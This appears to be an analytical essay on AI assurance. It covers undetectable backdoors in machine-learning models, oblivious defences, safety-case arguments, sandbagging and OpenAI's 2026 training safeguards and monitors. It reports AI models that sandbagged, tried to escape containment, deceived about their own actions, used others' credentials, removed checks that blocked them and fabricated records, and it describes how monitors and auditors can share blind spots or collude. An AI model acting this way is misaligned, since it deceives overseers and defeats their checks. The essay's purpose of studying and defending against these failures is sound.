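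Much of the result comes from the definition of trust. Without the assumption that $A$ is safe, the person has proved only that *if* $A$ is safe, $G$ stops, and $A$ could prove that too. A critic would object to calling a human solution "provably correct" when it depends on an unproved assumption about $A$. People fail the same test. Somebody could write a program that prompts a particular accountant to predict whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. She can never truthfully say that it stops, though a colleague who trusts her can.

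Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that people are strictly superior to AI. The theorem still applies to a better system that can handle $G$, because that system has its own $G$.

The result also holds for real machines, which are finite. In another version, $G$ stops at once if $A$ answers "$G$ will not stop within $T$ steps", and otherwise runs forever. A safe $A$ that runs for noticeably fewer than $T$ steps must answer "don't know", while a person who trusts $A$ can prove in a few lines that $G$ won't stop within $T$ steps. This limits what a system can establish about programs that consult it. But the firm's spending limit doesn't require the model to judge any programs, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

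### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Undecidability concerns questions about all programs, whereas cryptography can make a question about a single trained network impossible to answer in practice. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a supplier to train a model to judge loan applications. The supplier plants a backdoor and can then use the key to get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The model is as accurate on ordinary applications as one without a backdoor, so the bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

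A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training produced. The 2022 paper has separate results for inspectors who can only query the model (black-box) and those who can see inside it (white-box):

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Outputs for any inputs the inspector chooses | The architecture, every weight and the training data |
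| Which models can hide a backdoor | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the supplier tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Cryptographic assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain hidden patterns in random-looking data are hard to detect |

A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the black-box construction, the model contains a signature check and changes its answer only for validly signed inputs. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. However, TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that an engineer who looked closely at the architecture would see the signature mechanism.

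The white-box construction has no such visible addition. It uses a training method called random Fourier features, which fills part of the network with random numbers. The supplier follows the method but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Under an assumption called Continuous Learning With Errors, no efficient algorithm can tell them from ordinary random numbers. The assumption holds if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. A similar construction for small ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables, a problem called sparse principal component analysis.

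These results limit what people can prove from a model's weights. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers whose answers never change when the input changes slightly, and a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier. A slight change to the input can flip any answer of the backdoored version, so a sound verifier cannot certify it. If the verifier is also efficient, it must reject nearly all the honest classifiers too, since otherwise its verdicts would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. Conversely, if an efficient and sound verifier certifies most networks from some training method, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in them.

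The proof about the payment program is unaffected, because it holds for every model behind the interface, with or without a backdoor.

The theorems are about dishonest suppliers and do not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect backdoors planted through corrupted training data to usually be detectable, because existing methods can find traces of the corruption.

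Later work has extended the white-box result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 construction requires a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained networks don't have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with many layers and a stronger kind of concealment that holds however much computing power the inspector has. It also describes a 2024 method by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends white-box backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two of similar size that compute the same function. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, such obfuscation remains impractical, so this method is still theoretical.

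### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper considers several defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could train the model a little further, but signature-based backdoors can survive this. It could add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but it would need to know how much the supplier alters the inputs. The supplier could also prove that it ran an agreed training program with random numbers that the bank chose. That would block the white-box construction, but it wouldn't help a bank that also relies on the supplier to choose the training method.

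Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove every backdoor without looking for any. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The method adapts 1980s ideas for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose each question is a number $x$ from 0 to 999, and the user knows that the correct answer is the last three digits of some fixed multiple of $x$, but not which multiple. The supplier's model $f$ is right on 85% of questions, and the supplier chose the other 15% maliciously. To answer $x$, the user's program picks a random number $u$ and calculates

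$$f(x+u) - f(u),$$

keeping only the last three digits at each stage. Both $x+u$ and $u$ are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so each has at most a 15% chance of hitting a corrupted question. The difference is therefore correct with probability at least 70%. If the program repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, its chance of error is below one in 3,000. This holds even if $x$ is the very question the supplier wanted to corrupt.

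The user needs to know that the model is accurate on random questions, which a modest number of tests can establish. This evidence is weakly independent, but a model without memory cannot behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, because the questions in both come from the same random source. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only near the original input, where the supplier can corrupt every answer.

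The remaining premise, that the correct answers have the structure the method exploits, is about the world. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Even for a linear function of $n$ quantities, their basic method can guarantee an error below $\delta$ only if the model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 1,000 quantities, the model's error on those inputs must be 20,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept.

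Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language. The user's program would have to work out an honest report on this month's invoices from the model's reports on random sets of other invoices. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a more general reason for doubt, treating defence as a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When both sides have limited computing power, defending a class of functions can be easier than learning it from examples, but defence is impossible if the class is rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks are probably rich enough, because they can imitate any logical circuit of moderate size. A defence for them would then have to use some further fact about the task.

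## Which premises published safety cases rest on

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is harmless, but developers have to decide whether to train and release the next one. Some have said they will justify these decisions with safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. The strength of such a case depends on where its premises come from.

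### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their four types of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference).

An inability argument is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, while a control argument is only that it could not cause one under particular restrictions.

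In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm but argues that it won't. The developer first shows that the model has some safety property, such as never seriously disobeying the developer's rules, wherever testers can reliably judge its behaviour. The developer must then argue that the model will keep this property in deployment, which is harder because the model may meet inputs and conditions there that didn't appear in testing. Clymer and colleagues think convincing trustworthiness arguments for advanced AI will probably require fundamental research advances. One attempt, the Scientist AI argument, starts from the training method instead of from tests.

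In a deference argument, the developer consults AI advisors that are at least as reliable as human decision-makers and accepts their judgement that another system is safe. The developer also needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisors, because the worst possible advisor would call every system safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in the order given as models become more capable. If so, safety cases will depend less on what a model can do and more on what it is disposed to do, and eventually on another model's reports about it.

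### An inability argument step by step

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model could not support itself on the internet and accumulate money and power there. Adapted from Clymer and colleagues' template, the argument runs as follows:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of an attacker, lists the ways an unrestricted model could do this, such as selling its work online.
2. The red team chooses a harmless proxy task that a model must be able to do if any of these strategies is to work. One example is using a browser to open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs.
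3. The model fails the proxy task, even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on human demonstrations.
4. If the model had the ability, this fine-tuning would have revealed it.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the model itself, that it has not missed an easier one.
7. Therefore, the model could not support itself on the internet.

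Step 3 shows only that the model did not do the task, but the conclusion is about what it could do. Without fine-tuning, the developer would have to assume that the model tried its best. In the worst case, the model can do the task but fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduces the need to assume that the model is trying to perform well. It shifts the weights to make each demonstrated correct action more probable, so the model does not have to produce those actions itself first. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence of inability because it strengthens only the successful actions that the model takes during training, so failure may still reflect a lack of effort.

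Researchers can test step 4 by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. They warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds any person's.

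Clymer and colleagues list other ways step 4 can fail. The model may be able to use a method unlike the one in the demonstrations, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the fine-tuning. Step 4 therefore fails the substitution test, although the worst model now has to do more than feign incompetence.

Developers can add a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. This guards against strategies the red team missed and against better software that users might build around the model. It offers little protection against sandbagging, since a model that fails the hard version on purpose can fail the easy ones too.

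Inability arguments also become unavailable as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would have some of the abilities that such arguments must rule out. For cyberattacks, these arguments may already be unavailable for narrower systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Evidence that a model has an ability needs no premise about the model's effort, because a model cannot complete a checkable task without being able to do it.

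### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

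*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone who did not write the case looks for flaws in it, separately estimates the risk, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

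The dissent resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommended, in which outside experts argue that a system is dangerous while its developer argues that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues took the idea from an inquiry into a British military aircraft crash, which had proposed risk cases so that reviewers would look for possible failures. OpenAI instead gives the task to its own staff, who may share the training team's assumptions.

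The vetoes address a gap that researchers at Oxford and SaferAI had identified a few months earlier. The researchers compared the public documents of three leading developers and found no named person or team with the power to pause a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company's safeguards change between a model's training and release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and gives frontier models no live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. Employees can then give the model access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to *OpenAI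 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

These documents describe what a safety case should contain, and the topics that OpenAI's four independent assessors will examine also suggest its main claims. One of the assessors OpenAI has agreed to admit, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces these claims, and the table combines them with premises from OpenAI's guidelines and its November account.

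| Premise | Ground | If the worst model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training have no route to the live internet | Fixed software and the world: how engineers built the network | The reason survives if the model cannot alter the network |
| The same premise | Observed behaviour: OpenAI's strongest models tried to get out and failed | The reason fails; weakly independent |
| A stop command halts a research job's outputs within 35 seconds | Fixed software | The reason survives if the model cannot reach that software |
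| Nobody can alter the records of what agents did | Fixed software: storage that allows each record to be written only once | The reason survives |
| Training did not reward subversion | Training procedure: reviews of tasks and scoring | The reason survives for reviews by people, but supports no conclusion about behaviour |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Observed behaviour | The reason fails; weakly independent |
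| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Observed behaviour, as monitors recorded it | The reason fails; weakly independent |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests of the monitors, and interpretation of internal activity | The reason fails; not independent where it uses interpretation |
| Leaders will stop a run if its safety case fails | The world: people and their duties | The reason survives only if the model cannot mislead them |

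The premises in OpenAI's case that can be justified independently of the model mostly concern machines that engineers can inspect. They support the claim that a model cannot affect the outside world during training, though they can still be false, as the premise about OpenAI's sandbox was before the Hugging Face incident. They don't support the claim that the model is safe to release, because release gives the model access that containment had blocked. That claim needs the premises about the model's behaviour, so the case is least independent of the model when the model reaches the public.

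In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every situation and calls how well its measurements carry over a central research problem. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is mildly reassuring, since evaluators had feared that models would behave better in tests. But OpenAI adds that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

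Bad test results depend much less on such questions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about the reliance on listing risks one by one. The training case has this weakness even where its premises are independent of the model, because it also assumes that every serious risk has been listed.

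### Trusting the model or guarding it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby contrast two strategies. Developers can try to establish that the AI component itself is trustworthy, or they can surround it with simpler parts, some of which can be assured by conventional methods, so that safety depends on the AI component as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the second strategy because conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

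They acknowledge that a guard often needs machine learning as well. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them. Most systems therefore need some of each strategy. When a guard has to use machine learning, engineers can reduce their dependence on it by combining several different guards or limiting each one to narrow conditions.

In the invoice firm, the payment program is a guard that needs no learned model, but a guard against misleading reports would need one to interpret them. OpenAI's safeguards include both sorts. Network isolation is conventional engineering, while the monitoring system, according to Help Net Security, uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. If those investigators are no better assured than the model they watch, OpenAI is still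 following the strategy of trusting learned models, and is trusting more of them.

### Safety cases for finished models

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for arguing from finished models and neglecting design. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that in other industries, safety work begins at the start of development and continues until the system is retired. An engineer who cannot show that a planned part is safe can still choose a different one, but a developer with a finished model can only test it, restrict it, train it further or decline to release it.

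The criticism matters here because strongly independent premises come mostly from design decisions, such as choosing a narrow interface to the payment program. If a firm buys an unrestricted agent and only then asks for a safety case, the case will rest mostly on test results.

A defender of AI safety cases can answer that they already cover design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, and argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop. OpenAI's guidelines likewise require documentation before training continues, but they start at the reinforcement learning stage, after the developer has chosen the network's architecture and trained a base model.

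Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that established engineering methods run into unsolved scientific questions as soon as anyone applies them to advanced AI. Engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then specify the conditions in which people will use the system. This boundary is hard to draw around an agent that writes and runs new software, because the agent keeps adding parts to the system. And if people can ask a model for anything, a description of those conditions may exclude almost nothing.

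This is a good reply for the design of the model, since the architecture and training method do not determine what the network will learn. It is less convincing for the software around the model. Engineers can draw a boundary around the payment program today, and if they leave such choices until the model is finished, the safety case loses its best premises.

### Arguments with two legs

A safety case can support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs, in case one of them is wrong. For example, the firm could support its spending limit with the proof about the payment program and with a year of bank statements. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then

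$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}).$$

If the errors are independent, the second leg is wrong in 10% of the cases where the first is wrong, so both fail 1% of the time. If the second leg is wrong whenever the first is, both fail 10% of the time, so the second leg adds nothing.

Errors often coincide because the legs share a premise. Suppose both legs assume that the firm has only one bank account. If there is another, the proof does not cover it and the statements do not show it. Say this assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and independent errors bring each leg's total chance of being wrong to 10%. Both legs are then wrong about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if all their errors were independent. Adding more legs that share this assumption cannot bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 5%.

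A second leg can even reduce confidence. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) analysed a mathematical model of an argument with one leg based on testing and another based on verification, and found that entirely favourable evidence from a second leg sometimes undermined the first. This can happen when a flawless test record for a complicated program makes people suspect that the tests cannot detect failures.

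### When AI systems supply the evidence

Several parts of the same safety case increasingly depend on work done by learned models. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents to clean up training datasets. It also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour, and plans to make their audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has four automated layers before any human response. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

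Suppose the invoice firm uses one model to write test invoices, a second to grade the resulting reports and a third to monitor reports in real use. A certain kind of omission has a 10% chance of getting past each of them. If their errors are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If the models come from the same base model and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 10%. The manager cannot tell which figure is closer just from knowing that there are three layers of protection.

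Clymer and colleagues list several reasons why AI systems might fail together. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, a single input may disrupt all of them, or somebody may have trained them to misbehave when they encounter a certain phrase. They may also be waiting for a chance to misbehave together. Developers can measure shared mistakes by giving the systems cases with known answers and counting how often they miss the same ones, and can reduce the overlap by training them on different data. This test would not reveal deliberate cooperation, because systems that intended to cooperate later could make unrelated mistakes while being tested.

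Blind spots can also spread through a company's files. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in a shared codebase. The next agent learns from this material, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal, so an agent's consistent oversights can end up in the tests meant to catch them. Human review does not fully solve the problem, because an agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did, and reviewers tend to accept that explanation.

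The researchers also point out that when a developer replaces a model, the monitor still applies the standards set for the old model until somebody updates them. A monitor's good record is therefore evidence about that monitor paired with a particular model, and the developer has to collect new evidence when either changes.

An AI auditor's report of misconduct can be much stronger evidence than a report that it found none. OpenAI's auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. If people can reproduce such a case, the finding holds regardless of which model made it. The value of a clean audit depends on how hard the auditor looked, since an auditor that couldn't detect anything would produce a clean audit for every model. Relying on a clean audit therefore requires the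 same kind of assumption as an inability argument, but about the auditor instead of the model being audited.

Developers can check an auditor's effort by planting faults and counting how many it finds. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests measure the detection rate for familiar kinds of fault. Applying that rate to unfamiliar faults requires the premise that the auditor works as hard and as well when nobody already knows the answer.

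A leg that shares less with the others would help more than another AI layer. The invoice firm could have an accountant compare a random sample of reports with the ledger. At OpenAI, the outside assessors may play a similar role. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. The assessors' staff and incentives differ from OpenAI's. But much of their evidence will come from OpenAI's training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour, so an event that OpenAI's monitors missed may be absent from that evidence too. Mowshowitz also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will at least have the tools and computing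 power to run its own tests, which can uncover failures absent from OpenAI's records.
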